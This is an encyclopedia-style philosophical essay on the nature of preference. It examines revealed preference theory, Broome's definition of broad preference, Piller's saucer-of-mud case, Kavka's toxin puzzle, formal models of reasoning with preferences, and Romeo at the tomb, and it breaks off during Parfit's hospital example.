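# Preference and the Disposition to Choose: What Makes a Preference Genuine

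## Two concepts of preference

In decision theory, economics and philosophy, a preference is a comparative attitude, such as wanting soup more than salad, rather than simply liking soup. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy. Decision theorists use them to explain what makes a choice rational, and some moral philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. These groups share most of a formal apparatus but disagree about what it describes, in particular whether a preference is a state of mind that leads a person to choose or only a pattern in her choices.

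A canteen serves soup, salad and cheese rolls, and Ana would rather have soup than salad. She has a *strict preference*, which logicians write soup ≻ salad. If she ranked the two equally, she would be *indifferent* between them, written soup ~ salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists the properties that most writers take to be part of the meaning of these terms. If Ana strictly prefers soup to salad, she does not strictly prefer salad to soup. If soup ~ salad, then salad ~ soup, and every dish ranks equally with itself. Indifference between two dishes also excludes a strict preference between them. A third sign, ≽, covers both cases, so soup ≽ salad means that Ana either strictly prefers soup to salad or is indifferent between them.

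Decision theory usually adds two conditions that go beyond the meaning of the words. *Completeness* holds when, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (A ≽ B or B ≽ A). Ana's preferences are incomplete if she has no view on how salad compares with cheese rolls. This gap differs from indifference because, if she were indifferent, adding a free biscuit to the salad should make her prefer it, whereas with a gap she may still be unable to say. Some gaps close when a person reflects, but others may never close. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

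*Transitivity* holds when anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If Ana prefers soup to salad and salad to rolls, transitivity requires her to prefer soup to rolls. If she prefers rolls to soup instead, her preferences run in a circle, and for every dish there is another she would rather have. With both conditions in place, the three dishes form a ranking, and anyone can assign them numbers, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 7 and 0, since only the order matters. Economists call these numbers utilities. In the simplest model of choice, which *Rationality, preferences, and utility theory* illustrates with a ranking of foods, the agent takes the highest-ranked option available, so Ana takes salad when the soup runs out.

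### Choices, dispositions and causes

This leaves open what makes it true that Ana prefers soup to salad. A definition of preference could refer to her actual choices, her disposition to choose soup, or a mental state that causes her to choose it.

The first answer comes from economics. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately and that economics should use rank orders instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to go further, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". On his proposal, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another *reveals* a preference for the first, and the theory needs no reference to her mind. Samuelson at first based the theory on three postulates, as the economist Stanley Wong records. Later economists made most use of the one requiring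 consistency: if she buys a when she could have had b, she does not on another day buy b when she could have had a. Economists have since turned this requirement into formal tests of choice data. "Revealed preference" now covers much more than the 1938 programme. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes a broad framework containing several theories, and Samuelson may later have changed his mind about the radical version.

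The original proposal has awkward results if it is read as a definition of preference. If the canteen has never served soup and salad on the same day, Ana has never chosen between them and so has no preference between them. A single choice also fails to separate preference from indifference, because an indifferent person has to pick something too. The simplest formal repair counts A as at least as good as B if the agent ever chooses A from a set that also contains B, and as strictly preferred if she also never chooses B from a set that contains A. But on this definition, anyone who picks something from every set of options has a complete preference relation, even over pyramids and pandas, and even if she had no view about the options when she picked.

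Defining preference as a disposition avoids the first of these troubles. A disposition is a property that shows itself under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits untouched in the cupboard, because it would break if someone struck it. Similarly, Ana can have a tendency to choose soup over salad even while she is asleep. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, the philosopher of economics Hausman accordingly treats "actual" and "hypothetical" revealed preference as separate views, and adds another version that depends on the agent's beliefs.

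The third candidate is whatever in her mind produces the choice. Even a vending machine has a stable disposition to release one bar rather than another when someone presses a button. *Mentalists*, who take preferences to be states of mind, separate people and perhaps the higher animals from machines, plants and institutions, which an observer can describe as choosing although they have no minds. Their opponents reply that economics should not concern itself with mental processes, and some, such as Ken Binmore, deny that preferences cause choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sums up the opponents' view as the claim that preferences are just patterns in choice-behaviour, and identifies two common arguments against it, one from belief and one from causality. The argument from causality is that people say Ana took the soup *because* she preferred it, and a pattern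 made up of her choices is unlikely to be the cause of those same choices.

### Broome's definition, clause by clause

The philosopher John Broome works with a definition of the third kind. His paper *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) begins from what rationality requires of people, for instance that they hold no contradictory beliefs and intend nothing they believe impossible, and it asks whether a person can bring her preferences into order by reasoning. For that he has to say what a preference is. He takes up a definition in common use and calls what it picks out *broad preference*:

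An agent broadly prefers a to b if and only if she is in a mental state that would typically cause her to choose a if offered only a and b.

The phrase "mental state" excludes the vending machine and a person whose hand goes to the left-hand tray because of a muscle spasm. It also separates the preference from the choice, which is an act. But it does not specify which kind of mental state is required, and most of the definition's problems come from this. A desire qualifies if it has the right effect, and so, on the face of it, does an intention, a habit of mind or an obsession.

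In the phrase "would typically cause", "would" makes the definition hypothetical, so it can apply even if nobody ever makes the offer. "Cause" means that the state comes before the choice and produces it, which Binmore denies. "Typically" allows for exceptions, and the literature on dispositions explains why a definition like this needs them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects counterexamples to the obvious analysis of fragility, that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. A fragile glass in good packing material would not break when struck, and philosophers say that the packing *masks* the disposition. A *fink* is a device that gives or removes the disposition at the moment of the test. For example, a live electrical wire may be connected to a device that makes it dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A styrofoam dish can *mimic*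 fragility. It is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone nearby hated the sound of styrofoam and tore the dish apart.

All three have counterparts in choice. Ana prefers soup but says "salad" by a slip of the tongue, which masks her preference. A child wants the blue cup until his father offers it, and the offer makes him stop wanting it. A diner who does not care which dish he gets takes the soup because the cook is glaring at him, which mimics a preference for soup. A definition that required the state to cause the choice on every occasion would get the first two cases wrong. If the definition requires only that the state "typically" cause the choice, Ana still prefers soup despite her slip.

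Broome's formula does not specify how often counts as "typically". David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's work on dispositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, offers a way to think about the question. On their proposal, an object has a disposition if it would respond in a *suitable proportion* of the fully specified situations in which the trigger occurs, and context helps to fix what is suitable. The proposal also allows for degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another and one diner more set on soup than another. But the proportion is hard to define, because there are infinitely many possible situations and no agreed way of weighing them. So "typically" is vague, though probably no vaguer than the ordinary word "tends", and it would be a mistake to expect a sharp line between a weak broad preference and none.

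The last clause, "a choice between a and b only", excludes third options. If the canteen also serves cake, and Ana likes cake best, she will take the cake, and we cannot tell from her choice whether she prefers soup or salad. When soup and salad are the only options, her choice can reflect the state that favours one over the other.

However, the clause makes the definition harder to apply to preferences between things that nobody could offer. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences mentions winning a particular prize in a lottery, and particular configurations of Paradise. To fit these under the definition, one has to imagine the offer, such as a power to fix the draw, and ask what the person would then do. This is usually possible, though sometimes strained. Preferences for objects raise a related difficulty. Mulligan, in *Is preference primitive?*, points out that people prefer Venice to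 Florence or Dickens to Dostoyevsky, and that these do not look like preferences between courses of action. Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of the logic of preference, suspected that to prefer one object to another is really to prefer some state of affairs involving the first, such as a visit to Venice, to the corresponding state involving the second. Mulligan doubts this, because "I prefer Sweden to France" can be the *reason* someone gives for preferring to live in Sweden. Broome's definition applies most easily to things a person can choose, and a reader who sides with Mulligan will want it supplemented for other preferences.

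### What the definition leaves out

Broad preference is close to a choice-disposition. David Lewis proposed that an object has a disposition when it has some intrinsic property that would join with the trigger to cause the response, if the trigger occurred and the object kept the property long enough. In the glass, this property is something about its microstructure. Broome's definition of broad preference is similar, with the offer as trigger and the choice as response, but it also requires the underlying property to be mental. Many other mental terms work similarly. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, notes that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances.

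Functionalists in the philosophy of mind build on this. They hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its *functional role*, which is what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Thirst, for example, typically arises from lack of water and, together with beliefs about where the water is, typically leads to drinking. The definition of broad preference specifies much less than a full functional role. It includes one effect, the choice of a over b, but omits the state's causes and its *collateral connections*, which are its links with the agent's beliefs and her other preferences.

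Broome claims that every *ordinary preference* is a broad preference. An ordinary preference is a preference as people commonly understand it, a comparative desire in which someone wants a more than b. The claim is plausible because wanting something more than the alternative normally moves a person to take it, and the definition of broad preference requires only that the state would "typically" cause the choice. Broome also claims that some broad preferences are not ordinary ones. For example, someone who has decided on a may be in a state that would cause her to choose it, even though she doesn't want it more. Together, these claims imply that meeting the definition is necessary but not sufficient for having an ordinary preference. Broome does not state the further conditions because, he says, they are hard to specify.

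The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh, who argue that economists often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box. A canteen manager ordering next week's soup can ignore the difference between customers who want soup and customers who have merely resolved to eat it. The difference matters when he asks what would happen if the resolution lapsed, or whether the soup benefits them. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, holds that even mainstream economics should clarify the concept of preference rather than let formal conditions and economists' working habits define it by implication. He defines a preference as a subjective evaluation that compares the options and takes everything relevant into account. If he is right, evaluation is at least part of what Broome left unstated.

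Philosophers or experimenters have supplied a test case for each of the other candidate conditions. One is that a preference must be separate from intention, so that a person cannot acquire it just by deciding to; the test is a prize for preferring a saucer of mud. Philip Pettit, writing in the same volume as Broome, looks instead to a preference's collateral connections, and the case of Romeo at the tomb tests whether a preference must work together with belief. A weaker condition requires only some minimum of order in the agent's behaviour, and a pigeon that circles left tests how little order is enough. A stronger one requires the *coherence axioms*, formal conditions such as completeness and transitivity. Worms and random shoppers test whether satisfying the axioms is enough for genuine preference, and gamblers with intransitive choices test whether it is necessary. Any verdict on the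 axioms also presupposes a way of describing the agent's options, and the case of a guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl shows why this is difficult. The last candidate is Hausman's, that the agent must evaluate the options and find something about *a* that counts in its favour over *b*, and the test is a man who turns on radios.

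## Preferring a saucer of mud for a prize: preference and intention

In an example from the philosopher Christian Piller, a benefactor promises two pots of gold to anyone who prefers a saucer of mud to a pot of gold. The mud has no hidden use. Piller thinks that a person could acquire this preference. Broome accepts that she can acquire a broad preference for the mud, because she can get herself into a mental state that would cause her to choose it over the gold. But she does not come to want mud more than gold, so she still lacks the ordinary preference.

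Piller's answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of reasons. A *content-related* reason for wanting something is a feature of the thing itself. For example, the fact that eating an apple is healthy is a reason to want to eat one. An *attitude-related* reason is a feature of the wanting. If it is kind to want to help a friend, the kindness is a reason to want to. Most philosophers deny that there are attitude-related reasons for belief, since a bribe for believing that the earth is flat is no evidence that it is. *Content-Related and Attitude-Related Reasons for Preferences* (2006) argues that preferences are different, and a companion paper, *Kinds of Practical Reasons* (2006), gives a short version of the argument. Someone may want rain because rain would be useful to him. If wanting rain would also be useful, say because it makes him look normal to his neighbours, that usefulness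 should count as a reason too. Piller concludes that "one ought to prefer what is such that preferring it is best". On this principle, an offer of two pots of gold for preferring the mud is an excellent reason to prefer it.

Piller illustrates the idea with a story by the economist Amartya Sen. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, the second takes the large apple, and the first complains. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and when the first says the small one, the second replies that this is the one he has. On Piller's reading, the first boy prefers the small apple when the choice is his, because that preference marks him as polite, and prefers the large one when politeness plays no role. Broome's distinction allows another reading. The boy would choose the small apple, so he broadly prefers it, but he wants the large one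 more throughout. This explains his complaint without supposing that his wants change depending on who chooses.

### Wanting and intending

Broome gives a more everyday example of the difference between ordinary and broad preference. A man intends to cycle to work because it is good for his health, but he prefers driving. If he had to choose between the bicycle and the car, his intention would cause him to take the bicycle, so he prefers cycling in the broad sense even though his ordinary preference is for the car.

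On Hausman's definition, however, the cyclist prefers cycling and merely enjoys driving more, if he has weighed his health against the comfort of the car and judged cycling better overall. But his intention and his preference can differ even on this definition. He may have decided on the bicycle last month, since come to think that the car is better all things considered, and not got round to changing his plan. His intention would still typically cause him to take the bicycle, although he would now prefer the car.

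So an intention can produce a choice that the agent's desires do not favour. Broome separates the two states by their roles.

An intention, unlike a desire, commits a person to acting. A woman can rationally want to spend the afternoon swimming and also want to spend it finishing her tax return, even if she knows she can't do both. But it would be irrational for her to intend both while believing that they were incompatible.

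Desires can also be much further from action. People can want fine weather on Sunday, or want their team to have won last night's match, but they can't intend either. They can have preferences about such things too.

The philosopher Michael Bratman emphasised that intentions control what people do. Once the man intends to cycle tomorrow, he has to work out how. He needs to pump up the tyres tonight and leave the house earlier, and he can't agree to drive a colleague to work. Instrumental reasoning takes him from intending the end, with a belief about the means, to intending the means. A desire to cycle may lead him to do the same if he decides to act on it, but he can also have that desire for years without doing anything about it.

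A person can also acquire an intention by making a decision, and this remaining difference matters most for the mud. When the man decides at breakfast to cycle, he intends to from then on, but he can't simply decide to want the ride more than the drive. He could try to develop a taste for cycling over several months, but the taste would be a result of what he did and might never come. For the same reason, Broome holds that the contestant can decide to choose the mud and so acquire a broad preference for it, but no decision will make her want it more than gold.

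### Can she even intend to choose the mud?

That verdict assumes that she can form the intention, which a well-known puzzle gives reason to doubt. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check for the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind once she has been paid.

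Forming the intention is harder than it looks. She does not intend to drink the toxin if she plans to take the money without drinking, or if she plans to form the intention today and drop it after midnight. At most, as Kavka remarks, she intends to intend. The contract forbids her from giving herself a reason to drink by making a promise to someone who would hold her to it or by hiring a hitman to kill her if she fails. It also forbids paying a hypnotist to implant the intention. Near midnight she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin.

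Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons that lie in the act or its consequences. They are not commands that people can give themselves on schedule. The million-dollar prize gives someone a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Reasons for action therefore constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs, which makes intentions "only partly volitional."

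The mud case now depends on what the benefactor rewards. Suppose first that he offers a choice between mud and gold, and gives the two pots of gold to whoever takes the mud. The contestant has a good reason to take the mud and can decide to do so. But her options are then mud with two pots of gold, or one pot of gold. Choosing the first is no sign that she prefers mud to gold. The definition of broad preference concerns a choice between mud and gold *only*, and in that choice she would take the gold.

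Suppose instead that he pays for the state alone. He scans her at midnight, puts any prize in her account, and tomorrow offers her the mud or the gold with nothing else at stake. These are the right options, but she knows that tomorrow she will have every reason to take the gold. If Kavka is right, she can't intend tonight to take the mud. She then lacks the ordinary preference, and she can't get the broad one by forming an intention.

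It makes little difference if she is sure that nobody will ever offer her the mud. She would then need a conditional intention to take it if someone does. Having this intention would do her no harm, but she would still have no reason to take the mud if it were offered. Kavka drew similar conclusions about conditional intentions in an earlier article on deterrence.

Philosophers disagree about what stops her. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, reviews the main proposals. The strictest is that people can form an intention by deliberating only for reasons that favour the act. *Reasons to Intend* calls these reasons standard, and calls those that come from the value of having the intention non-standard. But people do seem to form intentions for non-standard reasons. Someone may decide tonight which of two jobs to do next week just to stop thinking about it and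 get on with her work.

Kavka's own condition is looser. On this view, a person cannot intend an act if she believes that she will have no reason to do it when the time comes, even if the intention itself would bring other benefits. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), asks whether a reason to intend could be enough without any reason to act, and his example of Ted suggests that it sometimes is. A curse makes Ted drink every vial of toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions last until he finds a sufficient reason to drop them. Ted will be ill tomorrow whatever he does, so he will have no reason to drop an intention to drink. He can therefore form one tonight and win the million, although he will have no reason to drink. A contestant who knew that she would end up with the mud in any case could win the gold in the same way.

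Mele infers that a belief stops the rest of us from intending to take the mud, because nobody can intend to do what she believes she will not even try to do. Rudy-Hiller looks for the obstacle behind that belief. He thinks an agent can't intend an act if she believes she will have no *motivating* reason for it, meaning a state of mind that would move her to act and explain what she did, whether or not it justified the act. Ted's persisting intention gives him such a reason. On either account, an ordinary contestant can't intend to take the mud, because she expects to take the gold and can think of nothing that would move her to take the mud.

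David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are notable dissenters. Gauthier argues that someone who forms the intention does have a reason to carry it out, because doing so is part of the best course of action open to her. In the mud case, if she intends to take the mud and takes it, she ends up with two pots of gold and the mud. If she never forms the intention, she ends up with one pot. Forming it and then taking the gold would bring her three, but Gauthier assumes that this plan is not feasible. If he is right, she can acquire the broad preference after all, but only if she would really leave a pot of gold on the table tomorrow because of a plan whose reward she already has. Few people would, so the majority view seems safer for ordinary contestants.

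Broome's verdict therefore needs a condition. The contestant can acquire the broad preference by decision only if she can see something in favour of *choosing* the mud, or at least expects that she would choose it. A prize for having the disposition is not enough. The contrast between desire and intention still holds, but in a weaker form. The cyclist has a reason to cycle, and when he decides to cycle he intends to, though he still wants the drive more. So a person can't form just any intention at will, but when she has a reason to act, deciding to do so gives her the intention and need not change which option she wants more.

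### Reasoning towards a preference

The difference in how people acquire the two states bears on Broome's original question, whether reasoning can bring preferences into order. Suppose a woman prefers walking to driving and biking to walking, but has never compared biking with driving. Transitivity requires that, if she keeps those two preferences, she also prefer biking to driving. She might reason her way to that preference in two ways.

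In *second-order reasoning* she thinks about her own attitudes. She notes that she prefers biking to walking and walking to driving, and that rationality requires anyone with those preferences to prefer biking to driving. She concludes that she ought to prefer biking to driving, or else give up one of the other two preferences. So far she has only a belief. *Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras, 2022) describes reasoning about attitudes as a way of discovering them rather than forming them. To get from the belief to the preference, she has to intend to have the preference and then succeed.

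She can acquire a broad preference for the bicycle through second-order reasoning, because she can decide to take it whenever the choice is between it and the car. She can't acquire an ordinary preference this way, any more than she could come to believe something by intending to believe it.

The toxin puzzle makes even the first half of this less secure. Rationality requires her to have a certain preference, but that requirement concerns the preference and gives her no reason to get on a bicycle. In this respect it resembles the two pots of gold. If she has never compared the bicycle with the car, this may not matter. Kavka says that we can't intend without a reason to act "at least when" there are substantial reasons against acting, and she has nothing against the bicycle, so she can just decide on it. But if she already prefers driving to biking, so that her preferences run in a circle,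 she has a reason to acquire the disposition and what she sees as reasons against acting on it. The money-pump argument, which claims that a clever trader can drain money from someone with circular preferences, would give her a practical reason as well, if it succeeds.

In *first-order reasoning* she thinks about the options, not about her preferences. She says to herself, "Rather walk than drive; rather bike than walk; so rather bike than drive." Ordinary reasoning with beliefs is similar. Someone who reasons "It is raining; rain makes the path muddy; so the path is muddy" is thinking about rain and mud, not about his own beliefs. Reasoning with other attitudes needs a word that shows which attitude the reasoner has toward the content. "I shall take an umbrella" can express an intention, where "I will take an umbrella" would express a prediction. For preferences, the word is "rather". Dietrich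 and Staras report that Broome owes this observation to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy.

If this kind of reasoning is possible, it ends in the preference itself, so she needs no decision to move from a belief to a want. That makes it the right kind of process for ordinary preferences. It fits broad preferences less well, because they may be desires, intentions or habits, and "rather" does not express all of these. Broome is cautious even about ordinary preferences, since the same words might express beliefs about which option is better.

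### What reasoning can and cannot put in order

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, built a formal model of Broome's account to find out how much order people could achieve if they can reason with preferences in this first-order way.

In the model, a mental state consists of an attitude and its content. Intending to swim is the pair (I swim, intention), and preferring swimming to eating is the triple (I swim, I eat, preference). A person's states at one time form a set C. A reasoning rule consists of a set of premise states P and a conclusion state c. If C contains every state in P, the rule adds c, giving C ∪ {c}. Otherwise C stays the same. The person applies her rules until they have nothing left to add. A set of rules *achieves* a requirement of rationality if she meets the requirement at the end, whatever states she began with. The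 rules should also *preserve consistency*, which means that if a rational person could have all the initial states together, a rational person could also have all the final states together.

Dietrich and colleagues then sort requirements by their logical form.

Under a *closedness* requirement, anyone who has certain mental states must also have a particular further one. Transitivity is an example, and so is the requirement to believe q if one believes p and believes that if p then q. For any theory of rationality, some set of rules achieves all its closedness requirements and preserves consistency. The proof gives the person one rule for each requirement. If a fully rational person could have the same initial states as her, that fully rational person would also have every state the rules add, so adding them can't cause a conflict.

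A *consistency* requirement forbids having certain states together, such as preferring the bicycle to the car and the car to the bicycle. No set of rules achieves any requirement of this form, because reasoning, as Broome understands it, only adds states. Someone who starts with the forbidden combination will still have it when she finishes reasoning.

Together these results have an odd consequence for circular preferences. Suppose that a woman prefers biking to walking, walking to driving, and driving to biking. Transitivity lets her infer that she would rather bike than drive, rather walk than bike, and rather drive than walk. Since she keeps her original preferences, she now prefers each way of travelling to each of the others. If she keeps making such inferences, she will prefer each one to itself. Her preferences are then transitive, in the sense that she has every preference the rule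 requires, but they are in a worse state than before.

Under a *completeness* requirement, a person must have at least one state from a list, such as a preference or indifference between the bicycle and the car. The rule "always come to prefer the bicycle to the car" achieves this without needing any premises. But if someone already prefers the car to the train and the train to the bicycle, the rule makes her preferences circular. Dietrich and colleagues prove more generally that if every state on the list could conflict with some otherwise consistent set of states, no rules can achieve the requirement and also preserve consistency.

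The negative results depend on Broome's view that nobody can reason to or from the absence of an attitude. He thinks automatic processes, which are not reasoning, normally keep people from having contradictory beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that reasoning can help these processes. It may remove the grounds for an attitude, so that the attitude disappears by itself, or produce a new attitude that displaces an old one. The woman with circular preferences may therefore lose one of them after thinking about the others, without having reasoned to its absence.

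The model also treats preference and intention as separate attitudes and connects them by a further requirement, "economic enkrasia". A person meets it if she intends one of the options she ranks highest among those she believes available. Broome's own requirement of enkrasia connects intentions with beliefs about what one ought to do. The two requirements can conflict. The cyclist prefers to drive, so if he believes he ought to cycle, intending to cycle satisfies Broome's requirement but violates economic enkrasia. A theory that counted his intention as a preference could not describe this conflict.

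Economic enkrasia is hard to achieve by reasoning when two options tie for first place. Buridan's ass stands between two identical bales of hay and starves because it can't choose. It could use a rule that leads it to intend to go left, but it could equally use one that leads it to intend to go right, and nothing in the model stops it from using both. It would then have two conflicting intentions and no way to reason itself out of either. Here too, Dietrich and colleagues think, a follower of Broome will probably have to rely on automatic processes.

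Dietrich and colleagues use the same idea to explain a familiar finding in behavioural economics. People often choose one of two options in one setting and the other in a different setting, although nothing that plausibly matters has changed, and each time they will pay a little extra for the option they choose. Economists tend to blame errors of reasoning, but Dietrich and colleagues propose that some of these people may have no preference between the options and make no error. Such people would have no preference to reason from, so automatic processes would settle the choice according to the setting. If those processes involve mental states that reliably cause the choice, each setting produces something very close to a broad preference in a person who wants neither option more than the other.

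## Romeo at the tomb: preference, belief and choice

Near the end of Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb. She has taken a drug that makes her seem dead, but the message explaining this never reached him. He drinks poison, and she wakes soon afterwards. Hausman uses the scene against the view that choices reveal preferences, and in *Discussion Questions on Rationality* he asks students what a revealed-preference theorist would conclude about Romeo. Romeo could have had a life with Juliet by waiting a little longer, but he chose death. If his choice reveals his preference, he preferred death to a life with her, which is plainly false.

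Like the man who cycles but would rather drive, Romeo chooses something he doesn't prefer, but he does so because of a false belief rather than an intention. Hausman describes the general pattern in *Rationality, preferences, and utility theory*. Someone who prefers x to y may still choose y when x and y are her only options, because she thinks her options are z and y. In Romeo's case, x is life with Juliet, y is death and z is life without her. He prefers x to y and y to z, and he chooses y because he thinks x is no longer available.

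Broome defines broad preference by what a person would typically choose if offered only a and b. The definition doesn't mention belief, but it gives the wrong answer about Romeo unless we assume that the person knows what is being offered. One could say that Romeo's false belief masks his disposition, as packing masks the fragility of a glass, and that "typically" allows for such cases. Or one could take "offered" to imply that the person knows what the options are. Either way, the definition works only for someone whose beliefs about their options are roughly right.

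### One act, many explanations

An observer who sees Romeo drink can explain it in several ways, depending on what she assumes about his beliefs.

| What Romeo believes | What he prefers, best first | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet is dead and the vial holds poison | Life with Juliet, death, life without her | Drinks |
| Juliet is asleep and the vial holds poison | Life with Juliet, death, life without her | Waits |
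| Juliet is asleep and the vial holds poison | Death, life with Juliet, life without her | Drinks |
| Juliet is dead and the vial holds poison | Life with Juliet, life without her, death | Doesn't drink |
| Juliet is dead and the vial holds wine | Life with Juliet, life without her, death | Drinks |

Shakespeare's Romeo is in the top row. If he knew that Juliet was asleep, he would wait, with the same preferences. If he thought that she was dead but preferred a life without her to death, he would put the poison away. The Romeo in the last row wants to live and drinks because he is thirsty.

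Beliefs also come in degrees. To account for this, decision theorists calculate an act's *expected utility* by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose life with Juliet has a utility of 10 for Romeo, life without her has 0, and death has d, somewhere in between. If he gives probability p to her being dead, waiting has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), and he drinks the poison if d is greater. If d is 2, he drinks only when he is more than 80 per cent sure that she is dead. If d is 8, he drinks as soon as he is more than 20 per cent sure. So his drinking could come from near certainty and a strong reluctance to die, or from a mild suspicion and very little reluctance.

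Watching more of his choices would narrow this down, but often not enough. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* describes a person who watches a series of coin flips and accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next flip will differ from the recent ones. Suppose the coin has landed heads four times, and she turns down a bet that pays £10 on heads for one that pays £9 on tails. Perhaps she commits the gambler's fallacy and believes that tails is "due". If she cares only about money, her choice implies that she puts the probability of tails above 10/19, or about 53 per cent. Or perhaps she knows the coin is fair and just likes betting on a change. The fallacy is a much more plausible explanation, but accepting it means assuming that she values money the same however the coin lands.

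Observing more bets on the coin could not replace that assumption. Suppose Dora thinks tails has a probability of 60 per cent, and a pound is worth the same to her however she wins it. Emma thinks the coin is fair, but a pound won on tails is worth one and a half times as much to her as a pound won on heads. When Dora compares bets, she gives a pound on tails a weight of 0.6 and a pound on heads a weight of 0.4. Emma's weights are 0.75 and 0.5. The ratio is 3 to 2 for both women, so they rank every possible bet on the flip in the same order. To tell them apart, an observer could ask them how likely tails is, or use other evidence from outside these bets, such as whether Dora also avoids last week's winning lottery numbers.

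Games create a similar difficulty. Ana and Ben want to meet for lunch but can't contact each other, and each has to go either to the canteen or to the park. Ana would most like to meet in the park, but she goes to the canteen because she expects Ben to go there. Her choice doesn't reveal a preference for meeting in the canteen, because she chooses only where she goes, and whether they meet there also depends on Ben. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that games show especially vividly why economists can't avoid referring to subjective states. He agrees that economists should want testable claims, but thinks they are wrong to infer that such claims must leave out anything unobservable. He recommends giving up the notion of revealed preference altogether.

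### What a preference is connected to

If preferences lead to choices only together with beliefs, then part of what makes a state a preference may be that it combines with beliefs in the right way, as thirst does. This is the idea behind the collateral connections.

Romeo's preferences have several such links. At the tomb he prefers drinking the poison to waiting because he believes that Juliet is dead. If she stirred, he would lose this preference at once, because he would still prefer a life with her to death. In a more ordinary example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she plans to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. If she changes her plan, or finds out that the wood is too wet to burn, her preference should change.

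Preferences are also connected with one another. In an example from Hausman's textbook chapter, Peter prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots. This preference is not irrational by itself under the economist's model of rational choice. But if Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy, the combination is irrational under the model, presumably because he knows what mouse droppings would do to him. The two preferences conflict only because of that belief. If he thought the droppings were a harmless medicine, his preferences would not conflict, though his belief would be false.

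Suppose a hypnotist has conditioned another man to drink from any blue vial. He is now in a mental state that would cause him to choose the vial over a glass of water, so he has a broad preference for it. But unlike Romeo, he would drink whether he thought the vial held poison or wine, and whether he thought Juliet was dead or alive. He would not pay for a blue vial, plan a journey to find one or be disappointed if the shop had run out. It would be odd to say that he *wants* to drink from the vial more than he wants the water, because his mental state lacks these connections to his beliefs, plans and feelings.

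Pettit (2006), in *Preference, deliberation and satisfaction*, gives a general account of what preferences are, what deliberation is and how the two interact. He starts from Amartya Sen's observation that satisfying the preference a choice reveals need not make the person better off. He then draws on a claim he and Michael Smith defended in 1990, that a desire is always in the background when someone acts intentionally but need not be in the foreground, among the things she thinks about when deciding.

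Romeo shows how this could work. As he decides what to do, he thinks about Juliet, her apparent death and the years ahead without her. His preference affects how he weighs these things, but it isn't one of his premises. He does not think, "I have a preference for death over life without her, and drinking this will satisfy it." A preference works the same way in first-order reasoning of the form "rather bike than drive".

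Pettit concludes that people deliberating about what they ought to do should not normally focus on what will give them the most preference-satisfaction, and that governments should not normally try to maximise their citizens' preference-satisfaction. In the mud case, the benefactor's prize gives the contestant a motive to think about her own preferences and how to change them. But if preferences normally respond to what a person thinks about the options, she would do better to think about mud and gold, and nothing she knows about them is a reason to prefer the mud.

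Intentions connect with beliefs just as preferences do, so such connections do not by themselves distinguish the two. The cyclist's intention to cycle, together with his belief that the tyres are flat, leads him to pump them up. To tell preferences from intentions, one has to look at which connections a state has. Suppose the cyclist comes out of the house and finds that someone has stolen his bicycle. His intention has failed, and he may be annoyed, but part of him is relieved that he now has to take the car. A man who preferred cycling in the ordinary sense would not be relieved. Similarly, a contestant who had managed to decide on the mud would be delighted if the benefactor's assistant gave her the gold by mistake.

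No single connection seems to be necessary. A depressed person may prefer one thing to another without looking forward to either, and a very patient person may show no disappointment. A preference needs enough of these connections but not all, just as a doctor can diagnose an illness from enough of its symptoms. Broome may have had this vagueness in mind when he said that the further conditions are hard to specify. This requirement also means that a creature must behave regularly enough to have any such connections, and Pettit worries about creatures too chaotic for that.

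### Preferences about what nobody can choose

Hopes and disappointments matter most for preferences that never lead to a choice. Hausman gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win the presidency in 2008, that Apple's stock double in value or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Marty could not choose any of these outcomes, but his preferences for them look ordinary. This is a problem for Broome's claim that every ordinary preference is also a broad one.

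But the definition needs only an imagined offer, such as a machine that diverts hurricanes, and Marty would very probably switch it on. Preferences about the past are harder to fit into the definition. In a well-known example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. The surgeons operate without anaesthetic and afterwards give patients a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she has to check which. He hopes he had the ten-hour operation, because then his pain is over.

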